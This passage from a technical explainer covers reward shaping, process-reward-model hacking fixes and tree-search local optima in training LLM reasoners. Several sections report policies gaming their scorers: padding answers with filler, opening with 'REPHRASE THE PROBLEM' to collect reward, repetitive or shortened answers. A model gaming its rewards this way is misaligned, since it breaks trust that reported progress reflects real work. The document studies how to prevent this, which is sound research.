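The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the question. If the final potential $\Phi(s_T)$ is always 0, every answer to the question gets the same extra reward in total, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and only the outcome reward separates good answers from bad ones. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the potential must also be 0 when training cuts an attempt short, which for a language model means when an answer hits the length limit. Otherwise a policy could keep a high potential by never finishing.

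The table applies this to the ticket problem, with filler as the third step. The last column shows what happens if the scorer wrongly raises its estimate to 0.95 after the filler.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward | Extra reward if the scorer overrates the filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A child's ticket costs 6 | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 2. Two adults pay 24 | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
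| 3. "A child's ticket costs 6, as found above" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | +0.15 |
| 4. Three children pay 18 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| 5. The total is 42 | 0.90 | 0 (end) | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Total | | | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Without the filler, the total is also −0.50. With a success reward of 1 for right answers, any right answer totals 0.50 and any wrong answer totals −0.50. The policy would gain nothing overall by adding a hundred filler lines or finding text that the scorer rates far too highly. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of extra reward gives this guarantee.

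### What the guarantee leaves open

The same cancellation limits what the extra reward can teach. Counted from any step to the end of the solution, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s)$, where $s$ is the state before that step. Klassen writes this as

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking step $a$ from $s$, and $Q'$ is the same quantity with shaping. The subtraction is the same whatever the policy writes next, so each step keeps the advantage it would have had under the outcome reward alone. In training that adds up all the rewards to the end of a solution, shaping therefore does the job of a value model's baseline. A good potential makes the updates less noisy, which can save samples, but on average they point in the same direction as before.

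The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly training will find the best policy. Müller and Kudenko trained a program to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using each square's exact value as its potential, which should be the best guidance possible. The program's progress depended on its initial estimates of the return from each move. It soon learned the route when these estimates started at 0, but when they started at −1 or 1, it had not settled on a route after 100,000 training steps.

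Finally, potential-based shaping preserves whatever the outcome reward favours, including behaviour it rewards by mistake. In the PURE experiments, the checker accepted repetitive answers as long as the result was right. Shaping would not have removed the reward for those answers.

### Subtracting a solution's average score

An ordinary PRM score is not a difference between potentials, so adding it to a verifiable reward can change which answer is best. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted two methods for converting such scores into a harmless form. The simpler one, generalized reward matching (GRM), subtracts the solution's average step score from each step score:

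$$F'_t = F_t - \bar F$$

Deviations from an average add up to zero, so a solution's total reward equals its verifiable reward. The other method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), adjusts step rewards only where necessary. It lowers those of a wrong answer until the total falls just below that of the best right answer, and it raises those of right answers that would otherwise fall behind.

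Forbes and colleagues tested both on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 exam questions from many subjects, with each step labeled 1 (good) or −1 (poor). They added each solution's step rewards to its verifiable reward and checked which solutions to each question had the highest total. The percentages below are shares of all solutions.

| Step reward | Right, with the top total | Right, below the top | Wrong, with the top total | Wrong, below the top |
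|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, summed | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

The 44.8% is less alarming than it looks because it includes right solutions that received less reward than another right solution with more good steps. The 3.2% is a clearer sign of a problem because in those cases a wrong solution received at least as much reward as any right one.

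Delta's 13.5% is a less serious problem than it looks. Delta's step rewards add up to the first step's score, so when the first step is good, a wrong answer in this dataset totals 1 and a right answer totals 2. A wrong answer can therefore rank first only if no right answer to the question starts with a good step, for instance because the dataset has no right answer to it. With the success reward of 5 that Gao and colleagues used, a wrong answer could never outscore a right one.

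GRM and ADOPS get perfect results by construction, and Forbes and colleagues only rescored existing solutions, without training a policy. In training, GRM has a problem that ordinary potentials avoid, because its average depends on steps the policy has not yet written. If the algorithm credits every step with the whole solution's total, the step scores cancel out and the PRM has no effect. If it credits each step with the rewards from that point on, as PPO does, the policy can still benefit from filler. Suppose a solution has three steps with labels of 1, −1 and 1. The average is 0.33, and after it is subtracted from each label, the return from the faulty second step is −0.67. Adding seven filler steps with labels of 1 after the mistake raises the average to 0.8 and that return to −0.2. The solution's total is still zero, but the update penalizes the mistake less.

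### Rewarding progress

A step reward that cancels completely is safe but teaches the policy little. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, start from the same idea of paying for changes, but they want the step reward to influence what the policy learns. They measure each change under a different policy, called the prover. If $Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)$ is the prover $\mu$'s chance of finishing correctly after step $a_h$, the step's progress is

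$$A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h) = Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h) - Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$$

Training then weights each step by $Q^{\pi}(s_h,a_h) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)$, where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $Q^{\pi}$ reflects the final outcome and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the progress term $A^{\mu}$. Unlike outcome rewards alone, this gives a positive reward to a step that helps the prover, even if the solution later goes wrong.

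Setlur and colleagues' update credits each step only with its own progress. If a step also received credit for all the progress after it, the terms would cancel, as they do for any potential, leaving only a rescaled outcome reward. Crediting each step separately lets the reward add new training signal, but it also means that Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover the method. The policy still has little reason to add filler steps, because they leave the prover's chances of success roughly unchanged and so earn about zero. It also can't gain by making a mistake and then fixing it, because the mistake earns a negative reward.

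An experiment in the paper's appendix shows why the reward has to be the change in the prover's chance of success. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step with the chance itself, $Q^{\mu}$, the policy learned to open its solutions with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover succeeds just as often after that line as before it, so the line received a high reward without making progress. Similar behaviour appeared in several training runs. Correct solutions would have received more reward, but the policy stayed in this local optimum, and only one of the four solutions printed in the appendix reaches the right answer. In theory the two rewards are equivalent, because they differ by an amount that is the same for every possible next step. But this assumes that each update compares all possible next steps, whereas real training samples only a few.

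### Choosing the prover

Using the policy as its own prover doesn't help. Training on outcomes already estimates how much each step improves the policy's own chances, so adding that quantity as a step reward changes nothing on average. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it succeeds after almost any step, good or bad.

One way to make a prover of adjustable strength is to let a policy try $K$ times and count a success if any attempt is right. Its chance of success is

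$$Q^{\mu} = 1 - (1 - Q^{\pi})^K$$

Suppose a good step raises the policy's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3. With $K = 4$, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.76, so the reward for the step is 0.42, about twice the 0.2 it would be under the policy itself. With $K = 32$, the prover's chance rises from 0.97 to almost 1, so the reward for the same step is only 0.03.

Setlur and colleagues proved a lower bound on the improvement from one small, idealized update. Up to a constant, it is

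$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^{\mu}(s,a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\Big]$$

The first term is large when the prover's chance of success varies widely across the steps the policy might take. The second is negative when steps that help the prover tend to hurt the policy. A good prover must therefore distinguish between the policy's steps without ranking them in the opposite order, but it need not be stronger than the policy.

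The first test was a toy task in which a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens. With a suitable prover, the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 updates, while outcome rewards alone were ineffective. Provers that were much weaker or much stronger helped little.

The paper's main training experiment used Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on the MATH dataset. With both, progress rewards raised test accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training. The paper's outcome reward compares the final answer with the known one, so progress rewards beat a rule-based reward. Math-Shepherd and DeepSeekMath had not made that comparison for their PRMs. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both policies, even though both soon overtook it.

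The policies trained on progress also kept more variety in their answers. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the policy trained on outcomes alone solved fewer problems than the fine-tuned model that preceded it. The progress-trained policy solved more than the outcome-trained one at every number of attempts up to 128.

Labelling the scorer's training data takes a lot of compute. Setlur and colleagues trained their scorer, which they call a process advantage verifier, on more than 300,000 partial solutions for each policy. At 20 completions per partial solution, that is about 6 million completions. They kept the scorer fixed throughout reinforcement learning, which avoided the retraining that DeepSeek complained about. But they capped answers at 512 tokens. R1-Zero's answers ran to thousands, and labelling them this way would take many more completions, each much longer. Setlur and colleagues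 acknowledge that the scorer's errors also limit the method. They suggest running the prover during training instead of learning to predict its success, which would remove those errors but require new completions for every update.

### PRIME: a scorer that keeps learning

A fixed scorer becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from its training data. PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), updates the scorer alongside the policy and needs no step labels to do so. Its scorer is itself a language model, and the reward for each token $y_t$ is a log-probability ratio:

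$$r_t = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the scorer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. If the scorer gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token's reward is $\beta \ln 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole answer, and training raises this score for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. The scorer is therefore trained as an outcome model, and the token rewards are a by-product. Because every token has a reward, the answer doesn't have to be divided into steps.

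PRIME updates its scorer on answers that the policy has just written and the checker has just marked, so it needs no extra data. This removes a large part of DeepSeek's objection to retraining. PRIME still needs extra compute, because the scorer and the reference model must both process every answer and the scorer needs its own updates.

Frequent updates should also make exploits short-lived. If the policy starts to earn reward by padding wrong answers, the checker marks those answers wrong and the next update lowers their scores. But the checker marks a padded answer right if its result is correct, so PRIME misses the same flaws as its checker.

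Every update of the scorer needs known answers. The by-product rewards can also be poor guides to individual steps. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out that training on outcomes constrains only the total reward, not how it is divided among the steps. They tested a scorer of this type, without PRIME's continual updates, in beam search, which repeatedly extends the highest-scoring partial solutions. With 100 samples per problem and scorers built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, beam search solved 52.6% of 500 MATH problems using this scorer and 60.1% using a conventional PRM.

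### Conditional reward modelling

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, conditional reward modelling (CRM), ties the steps to the outcome through the rules of probability. Their scorer estimates $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ is the one that puts the solution beyond rescue, given that the earlier steps did not. The probability that a solution is still sound after step $t$ is then

$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1 - h(k)\big)$$

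and the reward for a step is

$$r_t = \ln\big(1 - h(t)\big)$$

For answer B, the wrong ticket solution, the scorer might estimate $h$ at 0.02, 0.03, 0.60 and 0.10 for the four steps. The rewards are then −0.02, −0.03, −0.92 and −0.11, and the estimated chance that the whole solution is right is $0.98 \times 0.97 \times 0.40 \times 0.90 \approx 0.34$. No reward can be above zero, so an extra step can't raise the total.

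The scorer learns from the rollout-labelled Math-Shepherd dataset. For right answers, training raises $S(T)$, the value at the last step. For wrong answers, it lowers $S(T)$ and raises the probability of failure at the step where the labels place the first error. Zhang and colleagues found that training with a tenth of these error locations gave about half the improvement from using all of them. When choosing among 128 answers to each MATH problem, the scorer picked a correct one 38.2% of the time with no error locations, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 56.6% with all of them.

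Zhang and colleagues derive their reward from potential-based shaping, with $\ln S(t)$ as the potential. But the final potential in their formula is $\ln S(T)$, not 0, so the guarantee does not apply. Setting it to 0 would not help, because CRM is designed to work without verifiable rewards, and every answer would then receive the same total. CRM's total reward is the scorer's rating of the whole answer, so a policy that finds a wrong answer with a high $S(T)$ is rewarded for it. Adding a verifiable reward of 1 for right answers reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because a right answer with $S(T)$ below 0.37 still receives less than a wrong answer with $S(T)$ close to 1 ($\ln 0.37 \approx -1$).

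Zhang and colleagues tested CRM by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with it and with other reward models, without using known answers. With a conventional PRM, the policy's reward rose quickly while its answers filled with repeated text and its accuracy fell. Training stayed stable with CRM. The two reward models were about equally good at selecting among eight answers, at 53.0% for CRM and 54.2% for the PRM.

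Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Three of these have only 30 or 40 problems each, so the table below also gives averages over the other three (MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench).

| Rewards used in training | Known answers | Three larger benchmarks | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional PRM | No | 46.8% | 36.9% |
| PURE | No | 47.8% | 42.2% |
| CRM | No | 52.4% | 48.5% |
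| Verifiable rewards only | Yes | 50.9% | 43.7% |
| PRIME | Yes | 50.5% | 44.5% |
| PURE + verifiable rewards | Yes | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| CRM + verifiable rewards | Yes | 55.2% | 49.7% |

CRM beats verifiable rewards by almost five points on average across all six benchmarks, but by only about one and a half across the larger three. Much of the difference comes from AIME 2024, where CRM alone solved 13 of 30 problems. Adding verifiable rewards reduced that to 10, which suggests that chance has a large effect on a single attempt at so few problems. Most importantly, CRM without known answers did at least as well as training that used them. With known answers, CRM's advantage over PURE on the larger benchmarks is too small to mean much.

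The reasons for CRM's stability are less clear than the results. One ablation replaced the logarithm with the plain probability $1 - h(t)$, and two others applied a logarithm to the scores of ordinary reward models. All three variants led to hacking, and answers became very short. This makes sense for the two logarithmic variants, which penalize every step, so writing fewer steps reduces the total penalty. CRM creates the same incentive, but its policy did not exploit it. A plausible explanation is that CRM's scorer gives sound steps a penalty so close to zero that removing them barely changes the total.

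CRM's formula also has a drawback for long solutions. $S(t)$ can only fall, so a step that corrects an earlier mistake cannot raise it again, whereas the progress reward of Setlur and colleagues can rise after a correction. In principle, CRM's scorer should avoid this problem by lowering $S(t)$ only once a mistake can no longer be corrected, but that requires predicting whether the policy will correct it. The policy still learned to check its work. Phrases such as "wait" and "let's verify" became more frequent during training with CRM, while they hardly increased with the other reward models.

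### Counting step scores only when the answer is right

Where known answers exist, there is a blunter way to stop a wrong answer from profiting: ignore its step scores. Posterior-GRPO, a method for training models that write code, adds a score for the reasoning only if the code passes its tests. If $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $p$ is the reasoning score and $\lambda$ is its weight, a reward of this kind has the form

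$$R = o\,(1 + \lambda p)$$

Every correct answer then earns at least 1. Every wrong answer earns 0, however well it reads, and so does an empty reply such as "Thank you."

Right answers still compete with each other under the gated reward, and GRPO can magnify this competition. Suppose all four answers to an easy question are right and have reasoning scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93. With a plain outcome reward, the question would provide no training signal. With the gated reward, GRPO divides these small differences by their similarly small standard deviation, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The update then penalizes some right answers and reinforces others because of differences that may be only scorer error. As the policy improves, more questions reach this state and the scorer's influence grows.

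PROF, the method from Ye and colleagues' *Beyond Correctness*, samples more answers than it needs, keeps the right ones with the highest average step scores and the wrong ones with the lowest, and trains on their verifiable rewards. This limits the damage from any single update. For example, if PROF keeps half of the right answers, it can at most double the share of any one kind of answer among them. But training repeats this selection many times, so a style that the PRM overrates can still spread. That would explain why Ye and colleagues needed a separate rule against answers with only one step or too many steps.

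Posterior-GRPO's gating discards the step scores of wrong answers. When a question is so hard that every sampled answer is wrong, the policy therefore learns nothing from it, just as with outcome rewards alone. Yet Lightman and colleagues expected step scores to help most on such questions.

### What each repair needs

Yang and colleagues warn that every added reward component gives the policy something new to exploit. The fixes use different means to limit that risk.

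| Repair | Known answers while training the policy | Extra completions | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM and ADOPS | For every problem | None beyond those used to label the PRM | With GRM, filler can still shift credit between steps |
| PRIME | For every problem | None | The checker accepts bad solutions with right results |
| Posterior-GRPO and PROF | For every problem | PROF samples surplus answers | The scorer misjudges which right answers are better |
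| Progress rewards | For every problem | About 6 million per policy to label the scorer's data | The scorer misjudges progress |
| CRM | Optional | Those used to label Math-Shepherd | The scorer accepts a wrong answer |

For mathematics and programming problems with reliable checkers, the methods in the first three rows need little or no new data, and a laboratory that already runs GRPO has the known answers they require. Progress rewards need far more computing power, but unlike gated rewards, they can reward good steps in failed solutions. Only CRM can train the policy without known answers, and its protection is then no better than its scorer. Outcome rewards are not an alternative for such problems, because they also require known answers.

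## How does tree search get stuck in local optima?

Tree search, DeepSeek's other unsuccessful method, failed for different reasons. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* attributes part of the failure to a cap on how many times the search could extend each node, which could leave the model in a local optimum. That could describe two failures. Within one search, the few branches tried may not include the right step. Over many rounds of training, the policy may come to propose the same branches every time, so even a new search finds nothing better.

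### Why text is harder to search than a board game

A chess program can list every legal move, but a language model has no such list of next reasoning steps. If a step is 20 tokens long and the model has only five reasonable choices for each token, there are $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, possible steps. *Wider or Deeper?* (2025) treats the number of branches at each node as infinite in theory, because every call to the language model can return something new.

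Text also has no natural moves, so developers have to choose what counts as a step for search, as they do for PRMs. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025) describes steps ranging from a word to a sentence. Wei and colleagues also describe systems in which each node is a complete solution and each branch is a way of rewriting it. Smaller steps allow more precise guidance, but they increase branching and computation.

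Different branches can also contain the same idea. "3+4=7" and "4+3=7" are separate nodes in a search tree, even though the rest of the solution is the same. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) took 1,000 nodes from searches on GSM8K problems, sampled up to ten next steps from each, and grouped the steps by meaning. The average number of steps per group rose linearly with the number sampled, so most extra samples repeated an earlier idea. But the grouping model often ignored differences between numbers, so it may have exaggerated the repetition.

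Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, found the same pattern with Llama-3.1-8B. Most continuations of the same partial solution had a similarity score above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum, and partial solutions with more similar continuations led to fewer distinct answers. Some of this repetition is harmless, since a grade-school problem may have only one sensible solution, but it is harmful on a hard problem if the familiar approach is wrong.

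### What a cap on branches does

A tree with $b$ branches per node and $d$ steps has $b^d$ endpoints. At six steps, three branches per node give 729 endpoints and sixteen give about 16.8 million. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) points out that this growth often confines a search with a finite budget to the top few layers. Capping the number of branches lets the search go deeper, but it can exclude a step needed to solve the problem.

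Suppose a hard problem has one productive first step, which the policy proposes with probability 2%. The chance that $k$ sampled children include it is $1 - 0.98^k$.

| Children sampled from the question | Chance that they include the right step |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 8 | 14.9% |
| 16 | 27.6% |
| 114 | 90% |

Wang and colleagues allowed eight children at the root in their MCTS experiments and four at every other node.

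If the right step is not among a node's children, searching below those children cannot recover it. Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof that UCT eventually chooses correctly applies only to the branches in the tree. For example, if the tree contains only three poor first steps, more simulations only make the search more likely to pick the best of them.

Independent sampling avoids this problem. If the policy writes 100 separate solutions, each with a 2% chance of starting well, the chance that at least one does is 87%. In a tree with three children at the root, the chance is still 5.9% after 100 simulations. Tree search has the advantage when the difficult choice comes later. If only one attempt in eight reaches that choice, independent sampling wastes the other seven, while tree search can return to the same point and try again.

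Raising the cap on children per node doesn't always help much. When Wang and colleagues went from five children to ten in a simpler search on GSM8K, accuracy rose by only about half a point. GSM8K is a weak test of this problem, though, because its questions are easy and the right step is rarely so improbable. *Wider or Deeper?* removes the fixed cap by making "generate a new child" an option at every node. The search can then add children wherever that looks worthwhile, although it still needs enough samples to find a rare step.

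A search can also abandon a good branch that it has already found. Beam search permanently discards the lower-scoring partial solutions at each stage. MCTS can return to a neglected branch, but inaccurate scores may delay this for a long time.

### How training can reinforce the trap

DeepSeek trained its policy on the answers that the search found, then searched again with the new policy. Each search finds solutions that begin with familiar steps, training makes those steps more likely, and the next search is even less likely to try anything else.

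In the same example, suppose that the search sometimes reaches the right answer from a common but unreliable first step, and that each round of training on those solutions halves the probability of the better step. The table compares this with repeated searches without training, each using three children at the root.

| Round | Probability of the better step | Chance that it has appeared by now | Same chance without training |
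|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.7% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 10.0% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 10.7% | 21.5% |
| 50 | Almost 0 | 11.4% | 95.2% |

If the better step does appear early and leads to correct solutions, training makes it more common instead. The result therefore depends heavily on luck in the first few rounds. AlphaZero is less exposed to this problem because its tree includes every legal move as a branch, even those to which its policy assigns a low probability. In text, the tree includes only the steps that the policy samples.

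Training on outcome rewards also uses only what the policy samples, but GRPO partly avoids reinforcing an opening step just because every answer in a group shares it. The group's advantages add up to zero, so their effects on the shared step roughly cancel. A method that only imitates correct solutions has no negative advantages, so it makes the shared step more likely with every update.

Most evidence for the loop comes from self-training without tree search. *B-STaR* (2024) reports that earlier methods stopped improving after three to five rounds, and warns that the policy may begin to write very similar answers. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that improvement usually stopped after two or three rounds, regardless of the model's capacity. The paper suggests that the model's answers become less varied as it settles on wrong answers to some questions.

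*R-Diverse* (2026) penalizes repetition, including the same skill in new wording, during self-play, where a model trains on material it generates. With an earlier method, R-Zero, the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. With R-Diverse, the score rose in every round and reached 52.6. This makes loss of variety a plausible cause of the decline, but it doesn't show whether tree search reduces or worsens that loss.

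A search that narrows too early can train the policy to narrow too. *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025) describes this in a search algorithm for general reinforcement learning. Once all the surviving paths start with the same action, the search never tries another first action, and the training target gives that one a probability of 100%, even if an alternative was almost as good.

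DeepSeek's description leaves it unclear whether the search tree or the policy got stuck. It blames the limit on extending nodes, which suggests the tree, but it also writes that "the model" gets stuck and lists the problem among the difficulties of scaling up training. Freezing the policy and raising the limit would help distinguish the two, but DeepSeek doesn't report such an experiment. If the search then solved many more problems, the limit on the tree was the cause, but if new trees kept producing the same few opening steps, the policy itself had narrowed.

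### Counting one idea many times

Rewordings of other ideas can draw the search away from the right branch, even when that branch is in the tree. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, trace this to the visit counts in UCT, which gives a larger exploration bonus to branches with fewer visits. In one of their trees, branches A and B used the same substitution and reached the same quadratic equation, while branch C used a different method. The search had visited A eight times and B and C once each. With an exploration constant of 1, the bonus is 0.54 for A and 1.52 for both B and C, even though the search has already tried B's approach nine times. Zhang and colleagues call this count fragmentation.

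They measured its cost in a multi-armed bandit, the row of slot machines on which UCT is based. The actions fall into groups, and all actions in a group have the same reward distribution, like several wordings of one idea. One version of the selection rule counts each action separately. The other uses the group's total count for the exploration bonus but still keeps a separate average reward for each action. Regret is the reward lost by not always choosing the best action. If $m_c$ is the number of actions in an inferior group $c$ and $\Delta_c$ is how much worse its average reward is, then over a large number of rounds $T$,

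$$R_{\text{separate}}(T) \approx 2\ln T \sum_{c} \frac{m_c}{\Delta_c}, \qquad R_{\text{shared}}(T) \approx 2\ln T \sum_{c} \frac{1}{\Delta_c}$$

The rule needs about $2\ln T/\Delta^2$ tries over $T$ rounds to establish that an action is worse by $\Delta$. Separate counting repeats this test for each equivalent action, so if every inferior group has $m$ equivalent actions, it eventually uses $m$ times as many tries on them. With a gap of 0.5 and 1,000 rounds, each test takes about 55 tries, so testing ten wordings of the same bad idea uses about 550 of the 1,000 rounds.

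The theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of actions with independent rewards between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the best action is alone in its group and that the shared rule is given the grouping. In practice, the best idea also has many wordings, which would receive extra bonuses too, and nobody supplies the groups. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for trees, but only for a fixed tree in which equivalent steps lead to identical subtrees and every endpoint has a fixed reward. Neither result covers a branch that the policy never generated.

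The result also concerns long-run behavior, but their searches stopped after at most 24 iterations per problem in training and 128 in evaluation. Both rules begin by trying every action once, so at a node with 30 branches, a 24-iteration search would end before the rules differed.

### Learning a count that rewordings share

To share counts without knowing the groups, Zhang and colleagues used a coin-flipping network, which estimates how often something similar has appeared before. The policy already turns the text at each token into an internal list of numbers, called a hidden representation. Each time a representation appears, the method pairs it with 20 random values, each +1 or −1, and a small added network learns to predict them. A representation that has appeared once has one set of values to match, so the average square of the prediction is 1. After $n$ appearances with different random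 values, the best prediction is their average, in which positive and negative values partly cancel. For a prediction $f(h)$ with $d$ values, the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{d}\lVert f(h)\rVert^2\right] = \frac{1}{n}$$

An average square of 0.25 indicates about four appearances. Similar representations produce similar predictions, so visits to one wording should also raise the count of another with a similar representation.

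For each node, the method averages these values over the 30% of tokens that look least familiar, leaving out isolated ones. The reciprocal of the average is the node's pseudo-count, $C$. The search then chooses the branch with the highest

$$Q(v,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M+1)}{C(v_a)}}$$

where $v_a$ is the node that step $a$ leads to and $M$ is the sum of the pseudo-counts of all the branches at $v$. In one geometry problem, two branches that continued the same algebra had pseudo-counts of 11.77 and 12.45, and a branch that used Stewart's theorem had 8.46. With $c = 2$, the value used in the experiments, their bonuses are 1.09, 1.06 and 1.29, so the search moderately favours the new approach.

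Across many nodes, Zhang and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.25 to 0.36) between similarity of pseudo-count and similarity of meaning. When they updated the network 16 times on one branch, the pseudo-counts of siblings with the same reasoning pattern rose by 5.5%, and those of siblings with a different pattern fell by 3.2%. Both changes are in the expected direction but are small compared with the complete sharing that the theorem assumes.

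### How much the pseudo-counts helped

Zhang and colleagues trained two models that could run code while solving mathematics problems, and tested them on problems from five recent competitions. In the table, DAPO is a variant of GRPO that trains without a tree, and "DAPO + entropy" adds an exploration bonus to it. Under direct sampling, the trained policy writes 16 separate solutions, and the score is the share that are correct. In the other tests, the 16 solutions come from a search tree, which favours answers that agree with the majority.

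| Training | Test method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Direct sampling | 21.63% | 51.96% |
| DAPO + entropy | Direct sampling | 23.92% | 53.38% |
| Standard MCTS | Direct sampling | 22.33% | 53.29% |
| MCTS with pseudo-counts | Direct sampling | 24.25% | 54.00% |
| DAPO | Standard MCTS | 27.54% | 59.67% |
| Standard MCTS | Standard MCTS | 27.83% | 62.13% |
| MCTS with pseudo-counts | Standard MCTS | 29.00% | 63.79% |
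| MCTS with pseudo-counts | MCTS with pseudo-counts | 32.79% | 66.50% |

Using pseudo-counts in both training and testing scored 4.96 and 4.37 percentage points higher than using standard MCTS in both. Most of that gain came from the search at test time. Under direct sampling, which better measures what the policy learned, training with pseudo-counts beat standard MCTS training by only 1.92 and 0.71 points. It beat DAPO with the entropy bonus, a simpler way to encourage exploration, by only 0.33 and 0.62 points.

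The gain at test time is also weak evidence about count fragmentation. Zhang and colleagues froze the coin-flipping network during testing, so visiting a branch no longer raised its pseudo-count or those of its rewordings. This left only a fixed preference for reasoning that had been unusual during training. That preference evidently helped, but it is a different mechanism from the one in the theorem.

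The pseudo-counts also determined which solutions the policy trained on. For each mathematics problem, the search collected up to 12 solutions, and the policy trained on the eight with the lowest average pseudo-counts. One ablation kept this selection but used ordinary visit counts in the search. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 30.63%, still 2.80 points above standard MCTS, so more than half of its gain from the full method came from training on unusual solutions. Qwen3-4B scored 62.17%, almost the same as standard MCTS, so its gain depended on using pseudo-counts in the search.

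Training on unusual solutions works against the feedback loop by giving rare approaches a larger share of the training data. The pseudo-counts can also reduce the visits wasted on rewordings. But they can't favour a branch that the policy hasn't proposed, so the 2% step in the earlier example would still usually be missing. They leave the estimated value $Q$ unchanged, so the search can still pass over a good branch with a low estimate. The method adds no more than 20% to training time.

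On factual questions that required looking up documents, the gains over standard MCTS were smaller, at 2.26 and 1.71 points. The trees for these questions averaged 1.82 effectively different first branches, compared with 4.05 in mathematics, so there were fewer distinct branches for the pseudo-counts to distinguish.

### Merging duplicate branches

Another fix is to merge reworded versions of the same step before the search continues. Wang and colleagues merged new nodes that had equivalent meanings. On GSM8K, this cut the text MCTS generated from 10,700 tokens per problem to 3,030, while accuracy went from 83.8% to 84.5%. On MATH problems, the tokens fell from 59,000 to 20,300, and accuracy went from 37.4% to 38.0%. *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (2025) groups equivalent steps and adapts the selection rule to the groups, and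 *Chopping Trees* (2025) merges equivalent steps to reduce the number of branches.

Huang and colleagues instead gave fewer children to nodes whose existing branches were nearly alike. With Qwen3-32B guided by its own confidence, MCTS then used about 14,000 tokens per MATH problem, down from about 134,000, and accuracy was 89% instead of 88%.

All these methods changed the search but not the policy, so their results don't show what merging would do over repeated rounds of training. In these tests, duplicates wasted a lot of compute but had little effect on accuracy. Removing them doesn't supply a missing step, although a search could use the saved compute to sample more children.

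### Starting again from the question

*Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of narrow branching in training. Its method, ROSE, generates one complete answer, picks a point where the policy was uncertain, and generates another answer from that point. It repeats this until it has eight answers, which form a tree because they share their openings. Each new answer has a probability $\varepsilon$ of starting again from the question instead.

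The shared openings make it possible to assign credit without a learned scorer. The value of a branching point is the fraction of answers passing through it that are correct, and a segment's advantage is the value at its end minus the value at its start. For example, if four of the eight answers are correct overall, but three of the four that pass through a certain point are correct, the segment from the question to that point has an advantage of 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25.

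If every branching point comes after the first step, all eight answers share the same first step when $\varepsilon = 0$, so a first step that the model samples 2% of the time has a 2% chance of appearing among them. That chance rises to 8.7% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 14.9% when every answer starts afresh. But more fresh starts leave fewer shared segments for credit assignment. Zhao and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ and measured how often at least one of eight answers was right, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

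| Probability of a fresh start | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.44% | 48.81% | 49.27% |
| 0.3 | 28.86% | 48.65% | 54.55% |
| 0.5 | 30.98% | 51.87% | 55.17% |
| 0.7 | 29.80% | 49.38% | 53.67% |
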